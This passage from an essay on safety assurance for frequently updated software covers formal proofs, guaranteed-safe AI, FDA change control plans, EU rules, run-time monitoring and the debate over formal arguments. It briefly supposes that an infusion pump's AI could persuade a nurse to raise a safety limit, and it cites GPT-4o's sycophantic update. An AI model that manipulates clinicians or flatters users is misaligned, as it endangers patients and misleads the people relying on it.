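The output is at most *r* whatever the model suggests, so the proof doesn't depend on the weights. The manufacturer can retrain the model every week without changing the proof. Of all the methods for trained models, this one comes closest to restoring the boundary that ordinary software has. For serious hazards, *R-BED* similarly requires the developer to name a control outside the model, with evidence that the control works, if the evidence about the model is missing or unfavourable.

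The guarantee covers only what the limit checks, so it doesn't ensure that the patient gets enough of the drug. If the pump's AI could also talk to the nurse, it might persuade the nurse to raise *r*, and the limit would let the higher dose through. So the manufacturer would still have to reassess what the model says to people after each update. A simple limit can't contain much of the risk from a chatbot, because a chatbot's whole output is what it says to people.

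### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending this kind of guarantee to much more powerful systems, using three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

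For the pump, the world model could be a standard equation for the concentration *C* of a drug in the blood:

d*C*/d*t* = *r*/*V* − *kC*

Here *r* is the dose rate, *V* is the volume in which the drug spreads and *k* is how fast the body removes it. Suppose the specification is that the concentration *C* never exceeds 5 milligrams per litre. If *V* = 20 litres and *k* = 0.1 per hour (invented values), a constant rate brings *C* towards *r*/(*kV*) = *r*/2. A verifier can therefore prove that any rate up to 10 milligrams an hour is safe for a patient who starts below the limit. Unlike the earlier proof about the ceiling, this one covers the patient as well as the software.

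Suppose a patient with failing kidneys, for whom *k* is 0.05, uses the pump at the same rate. The concentration then climbs towards 10, twice the limit. The proof is still valid, but its world model assumes a different value of *k*.

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs about a model of the world are not strong guarantees about the world. He also argued that the necessary measurements are often unobtainable and that the most worrying threats from AI are too complex to model well. For example, nobody knows how to write an equation for a persuasive chatbot's effect on a society.

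Supporters can reply that a world model needn't be exact if it is cautious, but a model that allows for a wider range of possible worlds lets the AI do less. The pump's model could allow for every *k* from 0.03 to 0.2, and the verifier would then permit at most 3 milligrams an hour. That limit protects the patient with failing kidneys, but it may be too low for a healthy patient.

Dickson also doubted that AI progress would make such modelling much easier in time to help. AI has since made proofs far less work to write, as the verification of xv6 shows. This removes one practical objection to the proposal. But people still had to design much of the specification for xv6, even though it is a small kernel whose intended behaviour they already understood well.

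## Agreeing changes in advance and checking them in use

A manufacturer that retrains a model every month needs evidence that each version is safe and permission to release it. If every version has to wait for a regulator's approval, users are always several versions behind. Regulators have begun to approve some changes in advance, and to consider relying more on evidence collected after release.

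### The FDA's change control plan

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets it get that authorisation in advance. Congress explicitly provided for these plans in 2022, though the FDA had already accepted some, as Al-Faruque (2026) notes in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

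The current guidance for devices that use AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It asks for the planned modifications, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA's December 2024 issue of the same guidance describes each part in detail:

- The *description of modifications* lists a limited number of specific changes. It states whether people or software will apply them, and whether every device gets the same version.
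- The *modification protocol* covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release. A table links each change to its tests.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and what they all do together.

OpenAI's tests of the separate changes to GPT-4o left that last question open, and the sycophancy appeared only in the combination.

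In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a monitor sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the monitor's model to reduce false alarms. The retrained model's sensitivity, the share of unstable episodes it catches, must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's.

Suppose the original catches 95% of episodes and the margin is 2 percentage points (invented figures). If the new version is really just as good, a manufacturer that wants an 80% chance of showing this, at the usual 5% error level, needs about

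*n* ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.02² ≈ 1,470

episodes for each version. Running both versions on the same recordings would usually take fewer.

The FDA wants each new version tested against both the original and the previous version, so that small losses don't build up. Similarly, if a competitor claims that its product is substantially equivalent to a device with a plan, the law requires the product to be compared with that device as it was before any changes under the plan. This rule slows but doesn't stop the kind of drift seen with DePuy's hip, because a changed version can become a predicate once the FDA clears it in a later submission.

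A version that fails its tests must not be released, but the manufacturer may test again if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan. An assessor should therefore ask to see every failed attempt, because a later pass may be due to chance.

### What falls outside the plan

A plan can't change what the device is for. The FDA's examples show where it draws the line:

| Device | Covered by the plan | Needs a new submission |
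|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity inside the margin | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software | Phones whose cameras meet a stated specification | A thermal camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
| Ventilator software | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

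In the ventilator example, the change was on the list, but the manufacturer couldn't follow the agreed test method. The FDA approves a change together with the way of testing it, so the manufacturer can't keep the change and replace the test method. A manufacturer that departs from its plan will generally be selling an illegal device.

IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from a forum of medical device regulators, also requires planned changes to stay within the original intended use, but it covers all medical software. According to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), the FDA's guidance for devices without AI was still a draft in September 2026.

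### Caption Guidance

The FDA authorised one of the earliest devices with such a plan, Caption Guidance, in February 2020. The software helps people without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart by giving instructions for moving the probe. No similar device was on the market, so the FDA wrote a new classification rule.

The rule requires the manufacturer to have protocols for future changes. These must state the level at which a change in the technical specifications or indications for use could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. They must also give the measurements, pass marks and methods of analysis for testing changes below that level. A version retrained to give better directions for the same images could fit within such a protocol. A version that began diagnosing heart disease would have a new purpose and need a new submission.

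This settles what counts as a minor change before the manufacturer has a finished version it wants to sell. The regulator can check whether the thresholds are strict enough, but outsiders often can't, because the published rule contains no numbers and the FDA's guidance allows manufacturers to leave trade secrets out of public summaries. Cassano and colleagues' complaint about having to trust experts still applies, although some of the experts here don't work for the manufacturer.

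### What triggers a new assessment in Europe

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. A change is a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, the Act explicitly excludes changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. A hospital that substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

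The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so developers should check which date applies to their product.

UN Regulation No. 156 covers vehicle software updates, whether or not they involve AI. A manufacturer needs a certified process for managing updates. For each update, it must assess and record whether any type-approved system is affected, and consider effects on other systems that the vehicle needs for safe operation. Type approval is permission to sell a model of vehicle. If the update affects approved characteristics, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority. Identification numbers show which approved software a vehicle has. GM's two ignition switches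 lacked such identification.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers that sign it send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. This could be a new capability, a serious incident or a new way of using the model, so the trigger is broader than the capability thresholds in developers' own frameworks.

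The trigger in the AI Act and the vehicle regulation is a change to the product, whereas in the code it is a weakened safety argument. If train drivers stopped listening to a warning buzzer, for example, a rule like the code's would require a review of the safety case even though nobody had modified the train.

### Turning assumptions into measurements

A developer can notice such damage only if somebody is watching the assumptions. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, proposed using the assurance case itself to decide what to watch. Rushby writes the argument as a theorem:

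*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ, *S* ⊢ *R*

The system *S* meets requirement *R* as long as the assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ hold. Once an assumption is an explicit premise, engineers can ask whether a program could check it while the system runs. For the infusion pump, with invented limits:

| Assumption | What to measure | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm sounds within ten seconds of a blockage | Time from the rise in pressure to the alarm | Any delay over eight seconds |
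| Nurses respond to the alarm | Share of alarms that someone silences without clearing the line | More than 2% in a week |
| The battery can power the alarm | Voltage while the alarm sounds | A drop below the level used in bench tests |

The first limit gives a warning before the claim becomes false. The second detects a change in people's habits, which no analysis of the software would find.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, also uses safety performance indicators, the measurements that Cârlan and colleagues tie to claims about frontier AI. Unlike an ordinary performance figure, an indicator is linked to a specific claim. If the pump's alarm takes eleven seconds, the team knows which claim is false and needs repair, whereas a fall in average battery life only makes the pump less convenient.

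Jaradat suggests storing the thresholds in safety contracts and comparing them with operating data. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* describes a framework in which monitors would reopen a claim in the GSN diagram when an assumption fails or confidence in the claim drops below a set level, such as 0.95. Only the design-time stage of the framework exists so far.

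### Moving part of certification to run time

Certifiers normally examine a system in its final form, but some systems adapt while running, for example to keep a damaged aircraft under control, and nobody can test every such situation beforehand. Rushby proposes that certifiers approve the safety argument and the monitors, which would then supply some of the evidence during operation. This would add to the usual assurance before release.

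Rushby recommends monitoring the safety of the whole system, because certified software components almost always do what their own requirements specify. In February 2005 an Airbus A340 lost two engines over Europe for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. The two computers that managed fuel transfer between tanks both had known faults. The aircraft relied on the one that seemed healthier, but that computer could not send commands to the pumps. Backup systems stayed off because the computers did not report that both had failed. Checking the computers against their detailed requirements would not have helped, because those requirements were wrong.

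A monitor also needs a property that can fail at a definite moment, such as "the pumps run at least once an hour", which a simple program can check. "The pumps will eventually move fuel" never fails at a definite moment, because the pumps might still start later.

Some assumptions are impossible to monitor directly. In August 2005 a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, pitched wildly because its autopilot was responding to essentially random data. The software that restarted a motion-sensing unit assumed that at most one of the unit's accelerometers was faulty, but two were. Checking this assumption would have required a reliable way to recognise a faulty accelerometer, and Rushby points out that fault tolerance would be easy if engineers could always recognise faulty components. As a partial remedy, he suggests recording how the software behaves in tests and raising an alarm when it behaves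 differently in service. Such an alarm may only mean that the tests did not cover a harmless situation.

Monitors can also cause harm. In 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines A300 were recovering from a violent upset when their displays went blank. The aircraft really was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, but a built-in check classified that rate as implausible and reset the system. A monitor that acts on its own is therefore a new function, and the safety case needs claims about what happens when it is wrong.

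### Staged release and rollback

A developer can limit the damage from an unnoticed fault by giving an update to a few users first. Suppose an update makes a pump fail dangerously once in 10,000 uses. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the manufacturer needs

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000

uses. If there are 100,000 pumps, each used once a day, and 1% of them get the update, this takes 30 days, with about three dangerous failures expected. Had every pump received the update, there would have been about 300 in the same time.

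So staging reduces the harm from a faulty update, but it relies on some harm happening to reveal the fault. It also does little against rare faults. If the update fails once in ten million uses, the trial has only a 0.3% chance of revealing the fault. The first users also have to resemble the rest and be able to recognise a failure. For example, the small number of users who tried OpenAI's sycophantic update seemed to like it.

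Rollback works best when the developer has decided beforehand what will trigger it. In its guidance, the FDA asks whether a manufacturer will have criteria or a plan for returning devices to an earlier version. The UN regulation requires that, if an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle can restore the previous version or enter a safe state. This requirement protects against a failed installation but not against an update that installs correctly and contains a dangerous fault.

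### What monitoring can't reveal in time

Monitoring gives a warning only when something measurable goes wrong before anyone gets hurt, as when an alarm becomes slower. A fault that needs a rare combination of events may give no warning, because every measurement can look normal until those events coincide. If Daniels is right about the A320 software, a fleet running L104 would have looked normal in monitoring until a particle flipped the wrong bit. Some harm also appears too late for a rollback to help. By the time patients with metal hips reported pain, the implants were already in their bodies.

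These limits matter for a policy the FDA is considering. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) released a discussion paper requesting comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, such as chatbots. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, stresses that the paper isn't guidance. In it, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Manufacturers could repeat the original benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review samples of real answers, and watch for drift. Katten, a law firm, adds that manufacturers may also have to monitor the underlying foundation model.

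Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, strongly favours the exchange. It argues that a study before release tests one frozen version on one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures nobody could predict. This argument works when failures are mild, quick to appear and common enough to count. That may be true of advice on treating poison ivy, but it isn't true of advice on insulin doses, because the first clear sign of a fault could be a patient in a coma.

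### Whether the rules require an argument

The schemes ask for different kinds of rigour:

| Scheme | What leads to reassessment | Explicit argument required? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | A significant change outside the plan or its test protocol | In part, through the impact assessment |
| EU AI Act | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | No, mainly technical documentation |
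| UN Regulation No. 156 | An update that affects approved characteristics | No, mainly records and a certified process |
| EU code of practice | Grounds to believe the justification no longer holds | Yes, for why systemic risks are acceptable |
| UL 4600 | A change or measurement that undermines a claim | Yes, a full safety case |

The FDA is the strictest about tests. It expects manufacturers to fix pass marks and statistical methods in advance, and to explain in the impact assessment how the tests will keep the device safe. But it doesn't ask them to set out claims, assumptions and the reasoning that connects them. UL 4600 does, though it is voluntary unless a regulator or customer insists on it. The EU code requires a justification but doesn't prescribe its structure, so either a few careful pages or a complete GSN diagram could satisfy it. None of the five requires a machine-checkable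 argument.

A pass mark needs an argument for why meeting it keeps the system safe. The pump's manufacturer could agree with a regulator that every retrained model must keep its dosing error below 5%, and meet that limit for years. Whether 5% is safe depends on the drug, the patients and how closely nurses watch them. If a hospital starts using the pump for a more potent drug, the model will still pass, even though a 5% error may no longer be safe.

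## Deciding how much formal rigour to require

Regulators rarely ask for a machine-checked safety argument, but reusing a safety case without one could still be unsound. The argument for more rigour runs roughly as follows, and Cassano and colleagues supply most of the first three premises:

1. Systems that change often have to reuse most of their safety case.
2. Reuse is sound only if the team can trace what a change affects.
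3. Tracing works only if the case records its dependencies, and if each step holds for as long as its premises do.
4. An argument with recorded dependencies and steps of this kind is rigorous.
5. Therefore reuse is sound only if the argument is rigorous.

Two further steps lead to formal methods:

6. A large case has too many dependencies for people to track, so the argument must be formal.
7. The worst failures are too rare to find by testing, so engineers must formally verify the system.

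The argument for rigour mostly goes through. The steps to formal methods don't follow in general, though each is right about some systems.

### Where rigour is necessary

For most teams, reuse depends on tracing, because they need to know what a change affects. A few can retest the whole system instead, as with a reactor's shutdown system.

Requiring deductive steps, whose conclusions hold whenever their premises do, is defensible because an engineer then only has to check the premises after a change. With a defeasible step, that check can miss a problem. For example, a new battery can silence the infusion pump's alarm without making the bench-test report false.

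Bloomfield and Rushby call their approach natural language deductivism. They argue that if the subclaims only strongly suggest the parent claim, either the step is fallacious or a subclaim is missing.

Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015) argues that replacing "we looked for hazards adequately" with "we have identified all hazards" makes a step deductive but only moves the uncertainty into the new claim. That is true, but the new wording still helps anyone reusing the safety case by giving them a specific claim to recheck.

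A team could also leave some steps defeasible if it marks them and somebody rereads every marked step after every change. That would be manageable with ten marked steps, but not with 500. So the argument shows only that each step must be either deductive or on a list for rereading. This requirement is weaker than the one Bloomfield and Rushby want, though most teams don't meet it. It also fits Cassano and colleagues' view that the logic need not be formal.

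### Whether a computer must check the argument

Graydon points out that people use "formal" for three things: fixed rules about which elements may connect, symbols in place of sentences, and deductive steps. An argument can have any of these without the others. For example, "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal" is deductive but contains no symbols.

A safety case with hundreds of dependencies needs the fixed rules so that software can follow the links, but its claims don't need to be written in symbols. Kelly and McDermid's tool followed links between claims written in plain English and left an engineer to judge each item it marked.

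The links do need an agreed meaning, however. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, complains that both common notations lack rigorous semantics. For example, the claim *x*/*y* > 3 makes no sense unless *y* is non-zero. If "*y* is not zero" appears elsewhere in the case as an assumption, software must treat the claim as depending on it. Rushby suggests interpreting each subclaim on the supposition that the earlier ones in the same step are true. This captures the dependency without letting two claims support each other in a circle.

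Formal notation becomes necessary when people can't judge all the items marked for review. A product with 20 independent optional features has 2²⁰, or about a million, versions, and nobody can review a million safety cases. Murphy and colleagues are right that in such cases the claims must be in a form a computer can evaluate, at least where they are about precise models. The same applies if updates arrive faster than people can review them.

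Writing claims in logic may also become easier. Bloomfield and Rushby have taken part in experiments in which language models turn English claims into triplets of object, property and environment. A reasoning program can then analyse the triplets, as *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) proposes. Somebody still has to check that each translation means the same as the original sentence.

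### Graydon's objection

Graydon asked whether anyone had shown that formal assurance arguments solve a real problem. Searches of four digital libraries produced 72 candidate papers, and Graydon selected 20 that proposed or discussed formalising such arguments. None provided substantial evidence that formalising them helps, or even that the errors a computer could catch are common. Only Rushby's papers acknowledged that the benefit was a hypothesis in need of testing.

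The objection depends on the difference between formal and informal fallacies. A formal fallacy is invalid because of its logical form, whatever the words mean. An example is "If the battery is low, the alarm stops; the battery is not low, so the alarm will work." The conclusion doesn't follow, because something else could stop the alarm, and a proof checker would reject the argument.

An informal fallacy depends on meaning, so a proof checker can't detect it. In Graydon's example, a program uses the premises that Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers to prove that Desert Bank is next to a river. An update can introduce the same mistake. Suppose the infusion pump's case uses the symbol *alarm* for a loud buzzer, and a new version sends a message to the nurse's phone instead. If nobody revises the definition, the old proof still passes, but it no longer shows that a nurse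 will hear anything.

Only one of the 20 papers cited evidence that fallacies are common in safety cases. The evidence came from Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. Two of them independently read three real safety cases, two about European air traffic and one about burying radioactive waste in Swiss clay. Together they identified 45 fallacies:

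| Fallacy | Number |
|---|---|
| Reasons that don't support the claim | 16 |
| Ambiguous or misleading language | 10 |
| Missing key evidence | 5 |
| Irrelevant material | 5 |
| Generalising from too few cases | 4 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 |
| Assuming that a whole has a property because its parts do | 2 |

Graydon observes that none of these kinds of fallacy is strictly formal, so it isn't clear that formalising the arguments would have helped. Formal fallacies may have been absent because they occur in deductive arguments, and these safety cases contained little deduction. If engineers made every step deductive, they might commit more formal fallacies. Rushby has reported that theorem provers found subtle flaws in his proofs.

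Requiring rigorous arguments in plain English would have made several of the 45 errors harder to commit. One air traffic case argued that European airspace is safe because each region is safe, without considering handovers of aircraft between regions. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules, the author would have needed a side-claim that safe regions add up to a safe whole, and a reviewer could have challenged it. The other air traffic case used four premises to support a claim that the design of flight crew training was valid, but only one concerned validity, so the step would be hard to defend as deductive.

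The study also reflects poorly on human review. Only 8 of the 45 fallacies were flagged by both reviewers, partly because one of them stopped marking a repeated fault after the first few instances. Even without that category, they overlapped on only 4 of 29, with one reviewer finding 22 and the other 11. If they searched independently and every fallacy was equally easy to spot, we would expect about 22 × 11 / 4 ≈ 60 in total, so the two together would have missed about half. The assumptions are crude, but the estimate suggests that a safety case can still contain fallacies after two careful people have read it. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) proposes using software to help, partly because manual review requires expensive experts.

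### Replies to the objection

Graydon also worries that many of the managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors who use the case can't read symbolic logic. If this leads to more mistakes than the proof checker catches, formalising the argument makes the system less safe. The danger is greatest when a system changes, because the people who modify it use the case to learn why it was safe.

Some researchers combine formal and informal content. Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019) work on machine-checked assurance cases but accept that people are the main readers. *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (2020) puts proofs inside a case alongside ordinary text. For each proof, the case records who did it, when, and with which version of the proof assistant Isabelle, which helps anyone who later has to decide whether the proof is out of date.

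Rushby replies that a computer can handle the logic and leave experts the parts that need judgement. An assessor could also remove a premise and see which conclusions fail, which is what somebody reusing a case wants to know. Graydon answers that experts can't review the premises separately from the argument. For example, a measurement of a program's running time may look fine until the reviewer sees that the argument uses it for a program that other tasks can interrupt.

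For incremental assurance, the better reply is that formal arguments are meant mainly to find out what a change has compromised, not to catch fallacies. Murphy and colleagues use them this way, and de la Vara and colleagues' survey shows that engineers find this task difficult. But neither study measured whether engineers do it better with formal arguments.

Graydon proposed experiments that could provide more evidence on whether formalising arguments helps. In one, a group of volunteers would look only for informal fallacies in an argument while another group looked for both formal and informal ones, to see how much time a proof checker might save. Other experiments would measure how fast and how well people from different professions read formal and informal versions of the same argument. Four years later, the survey *Assurance of System Safety* (2019) still described it as unclear whether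 formality increases confidence in an argument, and by how much.

### Why a confidence score is no substitute

A team might hope to avoid all this by calculating its confidence before and after a change, and treating a small drop as a sign that the change was minor. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, show why that is dangerous. They examined 12 methods of calculating confidence, and by altering the inventors' own examples they got implausible results from nine. (Bloomfield and Rushby write that all 12 failed, but the other three had no worked example that Graydon and Holloway could use for this purpose.)

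One of their examples has 21 hazards and a score for how well the evidence supports the claim that the designers have dealt with all of them:

| Situation | Score |
|---|---|
| Favourable evidence for every hazard | 0.80 |
| The evidence for one hazard turns out to be bad | 0.77 |
| The same, but with 19 of the other hazards listed as a single hazard | 0.08 |

An update that ruined the evidence about one deadly hazard would barely lower one method's confidence score, because good evidence about the other hazards masks the loss. Yet combining 19 entries in the list of hazards makes the score fall sharply, even though the system hasn't changed. Another method gave 90% confidence that a system was safe when the assessor almost completely trusted the list of hazards, and 86% when the assessor barely trusted it.

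Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that judging the logic and the strength of the evidence at the same time is why such methods fail, so they check the logic first and calculate confidence only for arguments that pass. The numbers can still be misleading. In their simpler method, confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidence in every item at the bottom. With 100 items at 99% each, that gives 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%. Deleting half the items raises it to about 61%, although the argument is now worse. They accept this because the deletion would normally leave a gap that the logic check should find, and because they use the numbers only for comparison. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* adopts their approach, also only for comparison.

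### Whether rare failures require proof

Testing alone can't show that software fails less than once in a billion hours. Engineers may have reasons to be confident besides tests and proofs, so this limit on testing doesn't by itself make a proof necessary.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe how this works for aircraft. Suppose the makers are 95% sure, before any operation, that the software has no critical faults. It then runs for *n* hours without a failure. Let *x* be the probability that a faulty version would have survived those *n* hours. The probability of surviving another 10*n* hours is then

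(0.95 + 0.05*x*¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05*x*)

which is at least 0.96 whatever the value of *x*. Somebody with no prior opinion would put it at only 1/11, or 9%. Bloomfield and Rushby add that a manufacturer needs assurance only for the first few aircraft and months at the start, and can extend it as experience accumulates. On this basis, about 10,000 hours of testing might be enough.

The 95% needs some justification, but this need not be a proof. For civil aircraft, it has mostly been disciplined development. Rushby wrote in 2015 that nobody had traced a serious aircraft incident to faulty software, as opposed to faulty requirements. (The A320 software recalled in 2025 may be an exception.) For targets stricter than about one failure in 1,000, Rushby's *Architecture, Arguments, Confidence* offers a choice between very strong analysis and redundant software.

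Updates strengthen the case for proof, because the team has to justify its 95% confidence again for each version. A team that relied on months of reviews and tests may have to repeat many of them, whereas a computer can replay a proof, and at Amazon most changes needed no further work on the proof. Other methods can also justify confidence that failures are rare, but formal verification can require by far the least work to renew that confidence after an update.

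### What the standards ask for

DO-178C, the guidance for software on civil aircraft, sets more objectives for software whose failure could be worse. Rushby (2017) counts 71 objectives for the most critical software, 33 of which need independent checking, and 26 near the bottom of the scale, five of which need it. Meeting the extra objectives doesn't necessarily require more proofs. The supplement DO-333 explains how a manufacturer can use formal methods for some of the evidence, but doesn't require their use.

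ISO 26262 recommends formal verification of software units at its two highest safety levels, which is a weaker endorsement than it gives to inspection. It also includes a rely/guarantee contract, written in plain language, for components that suppliers develop before they know which car will use them. A carmaker may use such a component if it can establish that the supplier's assumptions are true of the car.

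IEC 61508 goes further and highly recommends "formal methods" for the most critical software. Ladkin, in *The Use of Formal Methods*, objects that the term covers a whole class of techniques, so a company can comply without achieving much. For example, it could ask a summer intern to verify the design, but the intern might misunderstand the requirements, or the engineers might change the design afterwards.

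Ladkin, with a group of other software engineers, lists 26 specific tasks for which mature formal methods exist, so that an assessor can ask which of them a developer has done. He also proposes that the standard should require a chain of demonstrations:

- The requirements are unambiguous, consistent and relatively complete.
- The design meets the requirements.
- The source code meets the design.
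- The program on the processor does what the source code specifies.
- Errors such as division by zero can't contribute to a dangerous failure.

This would help with updates, because each kind of change affects particular links. A new compiler puts the program the processor runs in doubt but does not affect the match between source code and design. A rewritten routine affects the source code and everything after it, and a new requirement may affect the whole chain.

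"Relatively complete" means that the requirements rule out every dangerous behaviour that their language can express. Ladkin's example is a stable door. The requirements can cover whether to shut it before the horse bolts, but they can't cover poisonous grease on the hinges if their language has no words for lubricants. Similarly, they can't cover the danger from the pump's wireless link if they have no word for outsiders.

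### Whether formality would have exposed the failures

The answers below are judgements made with hindsight:

| Failure | Would explicit premises have exposed it? | Would a machine-checked proof? |
|---|---|---|
| GM's ignition switch | Yes, if someone had written that the airbags rely on the key staying in "run" | Probably not, since the software apparently worked as intended |
| DePuy's metal hip | Yes, since nobody could have supplied evidence about wear in the body | No, the missing knowledge was medical |
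| Boeing's MCAS | Yes, with a link from the hazard analysis to the 0.6-degree limit | Partly: a model could include a failed sensor, but hardly the pilots' reactions |
| A320 software L104, if Daniels is right | Yes, if the case had said that everything able to move the elevator is protected | Only if the model included flipped bits |
| Ariane 5 | Yes, the size of the number was a condition for reuse | Yes, tools routinely look for numbers that don't fit |
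| Nimrod | Yes, "safe anyway" supports no particular claim | No |
| A340 fuel system | Perhaps, since the backups relied on failed computers to report their own failure | Not against the written requirements, which were wrong |
| Boeing 777 near Perth | Yes, the software assumed at most one faulty accelerometer | Only if the model allowed two |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Perhaps, with a link to the list of rewards | No, nobody can specify flattery precisely |
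| Bun's broken page reloading | Unlikely, it was too small a detail | Yes, if it had compared the builds that users receive |

Explicit premises would have helped in most of these cases. A proof would clearly have helped only with Ariane 5 and Bun, where it is easy to state what the software should do. But this comparison makes explicit premises look more useful than they are, because the right premise is easy to write after an accident has revealed it.

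A list of public failures also understates the value of proofs, because it leaves out every fault that somebody caught before release. The 11 bugs that the verification of xv6 uncovered, for example, appear in no accident report. A story in Bloomfield and Rushby's paper illustrates the problem. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to put armour on its planes. The statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the engines, even though returning planes had only 1.11 bullet holes per square foot there, compared with 1.73 in the fuselage, because planes with badly damaged engines had not returned.

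### Choosing a treatment

How much rigour a part of the system needs depends mainly on the harm it could do, but whether a machine should do the checking depends more on how often the part changes and how stable its specification is. Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewing an update by hand takes 10 days, while a proof takes 400 days to build and one day per update to maintain. The proof saves nine days per update, so it makes up for the initial 400 days after about 45 updates, which is under four years for a product with monthly updates.

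If a third of the updates change the specification, and each of those needs 20 days of proof work, the average rises to about 7.3 days per update. The proof then takes 150 updates, or more than 12 years, to save as much work as it took to build. If AI cut the work of building it to 40 days, the proof would reach that point after 15 updates, even with the specification changing this often.

The level of rigour can vary between parts of one product. The infusion pump's manufacturer could have a computer check the proof that the dose stays below the nurse's setting, argue in careful English that the list of hazards is complete, and choose the menu's colours informally.

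Bloomfield and Rushby would probably object to the informal part. They also want assurance to take less effort where less is at stake, but they would keep the argument's steps deductive and accept weaker evidence, such as a less demanding kind of test coverage. That is safer for a part that seems harmless but may not be, as with GM's ignition switch. The table therefore applies only after someone has asked what else relies on the part.

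| Worst credible result of a failure | Rate of change | Specification | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconvenience | Any | Any | Informal reasoning and ordinary tests |
| Injury or death | Low | Precise and stable | Rigorous argument in plain language, with a proof or independent backup if failures must be too rare to test for |
| Injury or death | Low | Vague or shifting | Rigorous argument in plain language, which experts reread in full after each change |
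| Injury or death | High | Precise and stable | Rigorous argument with links that software follows, and proofs that run again with every change |
| Injury or death | High | Precise, with too many versions to review | Machine-checked argument built from templates |
| Injury or death | High | Vague or shifting | Rigorous argument plus a proven limit outside the changing part, or fewer releases if no such limit can contain the harm |
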